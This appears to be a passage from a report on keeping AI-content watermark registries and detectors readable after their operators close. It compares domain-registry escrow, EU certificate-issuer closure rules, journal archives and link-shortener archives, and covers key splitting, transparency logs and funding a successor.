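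India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it and, where technically feasible, embed "permanent metadata" or another technical means of showing its origin, including a unique identifier. They must not enable anyone to remove the label or the identifier. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer.

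But the Indian rules don't require the maker of a generator to give a detector to those companies or the public, so an identifier could meet the permanence standard and still become unreadable the day its maker closes.

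## Passing a lookup service to another operator

Internet domains, certificate issuers, journals and link shorteners all have arrangements for passing a service to another operator when the first one fails. These were made while the first operator was still running well. Watermark registries and detectors could copy many of these arrangements, although some have worked better than others.

### Escrow for top-level domains

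A top-level domain is the last part of a web address, such as .org. The company that runs one keeps a table of every name registered under it. If the company lost the table or switched off its servers, all those websites would become unreachable. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, awards generic top-level domains by contract. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), the contract for the next batch, sets out five stages for handling a failure.

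1. **Deposit.** The company hires an independent escrow agent that ICANN has approved. It sends the agent a full copy of its data every Sunday, and either a full copy or the day's changes on the other six days.
2. **Check.** Within 24 hours the agent checks that the deposit is complete and in the right format, and reports the result to ICANN.
3. **Release.** ICANN notifies the agent that a trigger has occurred, and the agent must hand over every deposit it holds within 24 hours. Triggers include the end of the contract, insolvency, the failure of a critical function, and eight days without a valid full deposit.
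4. **Takeover.** ICANN can appoint an emergency operator and change the internet's central records so that lookups go to the new operator's servers.
5. **Return or replacement.** The company can have the domain back if it shows that it can run it again and pays the costs of the emergency. Otherwise ICANN can end the contract and look for a permanent successor.

When the agent releases a deposit, the contract also automatically gives ICANN a permanent, free licence to use the data to run or transfer the domain. If the company stops paying the agent, the agent must tell ICANN, which can pay the bill and claim the money back.

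The eight-day trigger is new. The previous contract gave a company seven more days to fix a missing deposit after ICANN warned it. A missed deposit is a useful trigger because a company in trouble may well stop sending data before it files for bankruptcy, and a missed deposit can be confirmed without a court.

The emergency operators are also ready in advance. According to ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)*, three organisations have five-year contracts to step in: Nominet, which runs .uk, and the Canadian and Chinese national registries. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* lists the five functions they maintain, including answering lookups, publishing registration data and continuing the escrow deposits. They don't take over extra services such as web hosting.

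ICANN has changed how it funds emergency operation. Its earlier contract required each company to provide a financial guarantee, called a Continued Operations Instrument. Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* recounts that in September 2023 ICANN's board refused to exempt companies that run a domain only for their own brand, because it would have had no fund to draw on if one failed. The 2026 contract doesn't require a guarantee from any company. ICANN's *Proposed Next Round Base gTLD Registry Agreement* (2025) explains that ICANN and the companies had both found the guarantees difficult to manage, and that application fees and ICANN's own budget will now pay for emergencies. ICANN doesn't require companies with older contracts to switch to the new one.

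### Seven domains in emergency operation

ICANN first used an emergency operator for .wed, a domain for engaged couples. Its owner, Atgron, charged about $50 a year for the first two years and $30,000 to renew after that, so that couples would give up their names and others could use them. By late 2017 only 39 names were left and Atgron's contract with its technical supplier was about to expire. Atgron then switched off the service that shows who registered each name. Domain Incite reports that Atgron did this hoping to keep its customers' names working, since ICANN can step in when that service is down for more than 24 hours in a week. Nominet took over that December.

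The names survived, but finding a permanent successor has been much harder. ICANN and Atgron went through mediation and arbitration before ICANN ended the contract in October 2020. ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) announced a request for proposals from new operators, in effect an auction. Murphy's *Six more gTLDs shown the door, five may be auctioned* (2025) reported that nothing had come of the plan. IANA's *Delegation Record for .WED*, last updated in January 2025, still listed the emergency programme more than seven years after the takeover.

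The second case, .desi, was more orderly. Its owner asked ICANN to end their contract, and ICANN's *DESI to be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program* (2023) says that moving the domain to an emergency operator would keep nearly 1,900 names working. OpenSRS's *DESI transitioned to Nominet EBERO*, a notice for companies that resell domain names, explains that under emergency operation existing names don't expire but nobody can register a new one.

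The other five domains belonged to one company, Asia Green IT System, which seems to have stopped paying its technical supplier. The supplier turned off its services, and in July ICANN moved .nowruz, the only one of the five with registered names, to Nominet (ICANN, 2024). The other four followed, which left all seven domains with Nominet.

The .nowruz transfer was the first to keep the domain's security signatures working throughout, and Nominet credits close cooperation with the outgoing supplier. Those signatures depend on secret keys, which the daily deposits of registration data don't normally include. A watermark registry would have the same difficulty with its keys, and a supplier that hasn't been paid may not cooperate.

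ICANN also doesn't have to appoint an emergency operator when a trigger is met. The domain .gdn exceeded its downtime limits several times from 2018 onwards, and ICANN responded with warnings. ICANN also can't act only because it suspects that a failure is coming. It drafted but later withdrew a clause that would have allowed a transfer, under certain conditions, before any critical function failed, according to the December instalment of ICANN's *Proposed Next Round Base gTLD Registry Agreement* (2025).

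Seven small domains are a weak test of the system. The largest had fewer than 2,000 names, and nobody knows how well the system would work for a domain with millions.

### Certificate issuers that close

The European Union's eIDAS Regulation sets rules for how *qualified trust service providers* close. These providers offer certificates, time-stamps and similar services with a special legal status. Each must have an up-to-date termination plan, which a national supervisor checks. It must have enough money or liability insurance, and must keep its records accessible for an appropriate period after it closes. Since a 2024 amendment, it must also give the supervisor at least three months' notice before closing.

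The European technical standard for these providers, EN 319 401, also requires a provider that closes to tell its customers, transfer its remaining duties to a reliable organisation and destroy its private keys. The provider must arrange in advance to cover the cost of these steps if it goes bankrupt, as far as bankruptcy law allows.

An issuer can destroy its signing key because anyone can check old signatures with the public key. A watermark operator usually can't do the same, because the key or trained decoder that reads most secret watermarks has no public counterpart, and destroying it would make every old mark unreadable. The operator could still destroy the encoder, which isn't needed to read old pictures and which a forger could use.

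DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, failed before these rules existed. In 2011 hackers used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. The Dutch government took over running its systems to give public services time to switch to other issuers, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and no successor could change that. Similarly, if thieves stole a watermark's encoder, the detector's positive results would be doubtful even if a successor kept it running perfectly.

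These rules already help some signed manifests, because a manifest's time-stamp can come from a qualified provider. They don't apply to registries or detectors, and an issuer of C2PA certificates doesn't have to be qualified.

### Journal archives and link shorteners

CLOCKSS and Portico, the archives that many Crossref members use, collect journals while the publishers are still in business. CLOCKSS, which libraries and publishers govern together, stores copies at twelve libraries around the world. Nobody can read them until a trigger event, such as a publisher closing or dropping a journal with nobody else to host it. CLOCKSS's board then decides whether to release the journal. Journals released by CLOCKSS are free for everyone to read, while Portico usually opens its released journals to its member libraries. Publishers and libraries pay both archives every year, so the archives collect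 the money for a rescue before they need it.

In 2008 both archives released *Graft*, a discontinued transplant journal that its publisher, SAGE, no longer wanted to host. They have since released dozens of other journals. Their main weakness is that they can release only what publishers have deposited. In 2024 Martin Eve, who worked at Crossref, published a check of more than seven million articles with DOIs. He found no copy of about 28% of them in the major archives, even though Crossref's members are supposed to try to have their articles archived.

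Link shorteners had a similar scheme. In November 2009, several of them agreed to send regular copies of their link tables to 301Works, a service that the Internet Archive would manage. A member that closed would also transfer technical control of its domain name so that its short links would keep working (Kottke, 2009, *When URL shorteners fail*). Bit.ly, a large shortener, had already started depositing its table, according to the launch notice in *"301 Works" will archive shortened URLs via Internet Archive, etc* (Lauren).

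Bit.ly had a commercial reason to join 301Works. VentureBeat's *The Internet Archive* explains that Bit.ly's leaders feared people would stop using short links if they lost confidence in them. But joining was voluntary, and two well-known shorteners, TinyURL and Tr.im, were missing from the start. Archive Team's *URLTeam* points out that the scheme relies on companies handing over their databases. Unlike ICANN, 301Works could not penalise a company that sent nothing.

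Archive Team, a group of volunteers who save websites at risk, collects short links without the link-shortening companies' help by trying possible codes and recording where they lead. The same method would work on some watermark registries. At 100 requests a second, a program could look up every possible 32-bit number in about 500 days. With random 68-bit numbers, like the one in Adobe's example, it would need more than 90 billion years. Long numbers prevent clashes and protect private records from strangers, but outsiders can't rescue a registry that uses them.

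| | Deposit | Trigger | Who takes over | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level domains | Registration data, daily | Missed deposits, downtime, insolvency or the end of the contract | An emergency operator, then a successor if ICANN finds one | The company pays for escrow; ICANN funds emergencies under the 2026 contract |
| EU qualified providers | Records, under a termination plan | The provider stops | A reliable organisation named in the plan | The provider, from funds arranged in advance |
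| CLOCKSS and Portico | Journal content | The content is no longer available elsewhere | The archive | Publishers and libraries, every year |
| 301Works | Link tables, and the domain name on closure | The shortener closes | The Internet Archive | The Internet Archive, as the manager |

### What a watermark registry should deposit

A domain's emergency operator needs only the data because it already has its own software for answering lookups, but a watermark registry's successor needs both the data and the software that reads the mark. The following deposit would be enough to restart a service like the one the historian needs for her flood picture.

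| Item | What to include | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Every version still in circulation, with source code, trained networks and a copy packaged to run offline | Nobody can read the number |
| Version history | Dates of use, settings, thresholds and known faults | The successor can't tell which decoder to try or how far to trust it |
| Keys | Every secret needed for reading, stored apart from the rest | Marks that need a key look like noise |
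| Identifier table | Each number and the manifest it leads to, plus the last number issued | The number leads nowhere |
| Manifests | The signed records, with fingerprints, small thumbnails and saved trust lists | The historian learns only that a record existed |
| Test files | Marked, unmarked and damaged pictures with the correct results | Nobody can tell whether the restored service works |
| Domain name | Control of the registry's address, with renewals paid in advance | Old software can't find the new service |
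| Legal permission | A licence to run, copy and adapt everything, and to pass it on again | The successor risks a lawsuit from whoever buys the company's assets |

The manifests take up most of the space. At 50 kilobytes each, ten million of them need 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. An operator could follow ICANN's timetable by sending changes daily and a full copy weekly.

A registry should have its own domain name from the first day. OCLC could transfer its PURL service, now administered by the Internet Archive, partly because purl.org was a separate address. If a registry's address is part of its company's main website, the company can't transfer it without giving up the website's address too. The company could redirect old requests to the successor, but only for as long as the company exists.

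The licence should take effect when the operator makes the deposit, so that the agent withholds only the files until a trigger occurs. In some countries, including the United States, bankruptcy law can block clauses that transfer rights solely because a company has become insolvent. A licence already in effect is harder for a liquidator to undo, and technical triggers such as missed deposits or failed lookups don't refer to insolvency.

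The agent also has to test more than ICANN's agents do. A program can check a domain's data because the data has a standard format, but a decoder can be complete and correctly packaged and still fail on a different processor. The agent should start the packaged copy on its own computers and run the test files through it. If 300 varied files all give the right answer, the true error rate on similar files is probably below 1%, by a rule of thumb (three divided by the number of error-free tests, for 95% confidence). Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 files without an error.

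### What a presence-only detector needs instead

For a detector like SynthID's, the deposit would contain the decoders for each generation of the mark, the dates when each generation was in use, any keys, the thresholds and the test files, but no identifier table or manifests. For text, it would also need the tokenizers of retired models. If several companies share the mark, the deposit should include the table matching each company to its code.

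The test files matter more for a detector, because its result is an estimate of probability. The watermarked pictures are the most important to deposit, because the original company can produce thousands in an afternoon but a successor couldn't easily find more.

A decoder deposited in escrow is smaller than a registry but much more sensitive, because a stolen decoder would help attackers remove watermarks from new pictures as well as old ones. Google would probably never agree to deposit its current decoder with an ordinary escrow company, but it might agree to deposit each generation of the decoder when retiring it.

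### Who could enforce a deposit

ICANN's rules work because ICANN controls the central records of the domain name system. A company that refuses to sign the contract doesn't get a domain, and ICANN can point an existing domain at another operator without the company's help. No organisation has the same power over watermark registries.

C2PA comes closest to being able to require an escrow deposit from operators, since it maintains the list of algorithms and can change the resolver address in an entry. It could make a deposit a condition of listing a resolver. But developers choose whether their software uses the list, and Adobe runs a registry without listing its address, so a strict rule might lead more companies to stay off it. Large customers could have more influence. A news agency that pays to mark a million photographs a year could require escrow in its contract, as many buyers of business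 software already do.

Someone also has to monitor the registry for failures. ICANN's probes test whether each domain responds. A monitor for watermark registries would have to send pictures with known records, because C2PA's interface returns the same empty result for a lost record as for one that never existed. If lookups for all the known pictures came back empty, the monitor could raise an alarm the same day. Without such checks, a registry could lose half its records without anyone noticing for years.

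### Guarding the keys

Every extra copy of a secret makes it less likely to disappear and more likely to leak. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces the conflict. Suppose an operator wants any three of five custodians to be able to recover a key. It chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each custodian one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so three custodians can work out the key. Two points fit infinitely many parabolas and reveal nothing. (The real method uses whole numbers that wrap around like a clock, so that the guarantee is exact.)

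A trained decoder is too large to split conveniently, but the operator can encrypt it, give everyone the encrypted file and split only the short encryption key. The table compares this with simpler arrangements, assuming that each custodian independently has a 2% chance per year of closing and that nobody replaces those that close.

| Arrangement | Recoverable after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Custodians a thief must rob |
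|---|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian with the whole key | 82% | 67% | 55% | 1 |
| Five custodians, any three needed | 95% | 79% | 58% | 3 |
| Five custodians, each with the whole key | More than 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 1 of 5 |

Splitting the key among custodians helps a lot in the first decade but hardly at all by the third, because too many custodians have gone by then. To prevent this, a closing custodian can pass on its share, or the remaining ones can issue new shares while at least three are left. A library, a standards body and a public authority in different countries would make good custodians, since a single court order or budget cut couldn't affect all of them.

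### Personal data and other people's code

An escrow deposit can undermine a promise to delete records. ICANN's agents keep each deposit for a year, so a record that a company deletes today may remain in an old deposit for up to a year. That is probably acceptable for domain names, but the filmmaker who wants to send footage anonymously might object.

A registry could shorten the period and keep a separate list of deleted identifiers, which a successor would have to apply before reopening the service. It could also encrypt each manifest with its own key and deposit the keys separately. Deleting a key would then make every copy of that manifest unreadable, including copies on backup tapes. For this to work, the agents holding the keys must keep the key file up to date and discard its old versions.

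The successor may not need the whole manifest. An operator could deposit the generator's name, the date and a fingerprint in a file that the successor is allowed to publish, and put names, locations and editing histories in a second file that the successor is allowed to open only for a court or the person concerned. Some evidence would be lost, because the maker's signature covers the full manifest and a historian couldn't check it with only the public file. The operator could solve this by signing and time-stamping the public records before it closes.

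A registry that licenses a proprietary decoder from another firm can't deposit the code unless the licence allows copying. It should negotiate that permission when it buys the licence, since the other firm has little reason to agree once the registry is failing. Open-source decoders such as TrustMark avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them in registries that are meant to last.

### Who pays the successor

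Nobody took over the .wed top-level domain in seven years, even though a new owner could have sold names to couples all over the world. A closed watermark registry has nothing to sell, so finding a new operator for it would probably be harder.

A registry closed to new entries is easier to run than a domain. Emergency operators freeze a domain temporarily, but a closed registry can stay frozen forever because its table changes only when entries are deleted. The successor has to answer lookups, maintain the decoder and handle complaints.

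A guarantee from each operator would follow ICANN's old model. By the earlier endowment calculation, running a service for 30 years at $200,000 a year takes about $3.9 million in advance, which a start-up can't set aside. Operators could pool the risk instead. If 40 operators each have a 5% chance of closing in a given year, two close in an average year, and the pool needs $7.8 million to cover them. Each member's share is about $195,000 a year, almost as much as it spends on running its own service.

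The pool becomes affordable if one successor looks after all the closed registries. The same engineers and servers could handle many tables, so each additional registry might cost $20,000 a year. The annual contribution would then fall to about $20,000, plus a share of the successor's fixed costs. Based on these illustrative figures, one permanent successor for closed registries would probably be much cheaper than finding a new company each time. Nominet has a similar role as the emergency operator for all seven domains. A single successor would itself need a backup.

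### Copies held from the start

Several organisations could avoid an emergency handover by running the same registry together from the start. Each member of this federation stores every record and can answer every lookup, so if one closes, software queries another.

Replacing lost copies matters more than starting with many. Suppose five members each hold a copy, and each has a 5% chance of closing every year. If nobody replaces the ones that close, there is a 99% chance that at least one is left after ten years, but only a 70% chance after thirty. If the others recruit a replacement within a year of each closure, all the copies disappear only when all five members close in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is 0.05^5, or about one in three million.

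That figure is far too optimistic, because the closures wouldn't be independent. A change in the law, a fatal flaw in the watermark or a general loss of interest in provenance could cause every member to leave at once. CLOCKSS reduces this risk by storing its copies at libraries, which have reasons to exist apart from the archive. A federation made up only of AI companies would be more fragile than its number of members suggests.

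Companies may also be unwilling to share their registry records, because the records reveal who their customers are and how much those customers produce. Each member would also have to carry out every other member's deletions. Members could instead share only a directory of who holds which manifest, like the service C2PA has described, but this wouldn't create a second copy of the manifests.

### Proof that a record existed

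A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove any unnoticed. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has designed one for software supply chains, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Its method would also suit manifests. The maker signs a statement and sends it to the log's operator, who adds it to the log and returns a *receipt*, a small signed proof that the entry is there. Anyone with the statement, the receipt and the operator's public key can check the proof offline, even after the log has closed.

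The receipt is small because the log combines its entries in a tree of hashes. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry, then hashes A's and B's results together and C's and D's together. It then hashes those two results into one code, the root, which the operator signs. To prove that C is in the log, a receipt needs only D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. From these and C itself, anyone can recompute the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to each receipt. A receipt from a log of ten million entries needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. A receipt from a log with an entry for each of Google's 180 billion marked items would need 38 hashes.

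A receipt shows that somebody logged a particular record and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't restore a lost record. If the only copy of the flood picture's manifest was in a registry that closed, the historian has nothing to compare with the log.

Someone checking a picture could still learn something useful from the log if each entry contained the watermark's number, the date and the manifest's hash. Each entry would take about 50 bytes, so a log for ten million pictures would take up half a gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the manifests. Dozens of libraries could keep copies. What the person could learn would depend on which records had survived.

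| What survives besides the picture and its decoder | What the historian learns |
|---|---|
| Manifest and log | The picture's history, and proof that the record hasn't changed since its date in the log |
| Manifest only | The picture's history, if its signature and time-stamp are still good |
| Log only | That a record once existed and when, but not what it contained |
| Neither | Only that the picture has a watermark |

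A log would let people distinguish a lost record from one that never existed. It would also prevent a company that inherited a registry from altering old manifests or backdating new ones without detection. Entries would be permanent, however, so they shouldn't include names. The maker should also mix a random value into each hash and store that value in the manifest, so that strangers can't test guesses about what a private record contained.

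### What blockchains add

A blockchain is a similar list that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can close it, as the sole owner of a log could. But storing large amounts of data on a blockchain is expensive, so most projects store only a hash or a web address there and keep the file on an ordinary server.

Some digital collectibles have stopped displaying their pictures when the companies behind them went bankrupt or were closing down. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold tokens whose entries on the blockchain pointed to pictures on its own servers. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its website began redirecting visitors to a page about the restructuring, and the pictures disappeared. The tokens were intact, and their owners could still prove ownership. In April 2025, the pictures for CloneX, a collection from a studio that Nike was closing down, were briefly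 replaced by a notice from the company that delivered them over the web, but the studio was still able to restore them.

Some projects use identifiers derived from a file's content instead of web addresses. This avoids lapsed domain names, but somebody still has to keep a copy of the file. For a watermark registry, a blockchain could replace the log in the table above, but the operator would still need escrow or a federation for the manifests.

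### What exists for AI content

Most of these arrangements remain analogies as far as AI-generated content is concerned.

| Arrangement | Status for AI-content lookups |
|---|---|
| Handover to a public authority | Adopted for detectors, in the EU's voluntary Code |
| Termination plans | Required of EU qualified providers, some of which may issue time-stamps for manifests; no equivalent for registries |
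| Published decoders that anyone can save | Adopted by some companies, including Adobe and Meta |
| Shared directory of registries | Described by C2PA |
| Ledger of manifests with several governors | Proposed for news media in 2020 |
| Daily escrow and emergency operators | Analogy only |
| Archives that open after a trigger | Analogy only |
| Pooled fund for closed registries | Analogy only |

In 2020, Microsoft researchers proposed AMP, a forerunner of C2PA. It kept records in a database for fast lookups and proof of those records in a ledger that a group of media companies would govern together. C2PA's standard puts the manifest in the file and leaves registries to separate operators. This made the standard easier to adopt, since nobody had to join a consortium to sign a picture, but it left each operator to decide what would happen to its records.

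Escrow would be the easiest of the missing arrangements to introduce, because it needs no new technology and an operator can start with a single contract. The best time to start is while a registry is small, because its first customers can still insist on escrow and the whole deposit fits on one disk.
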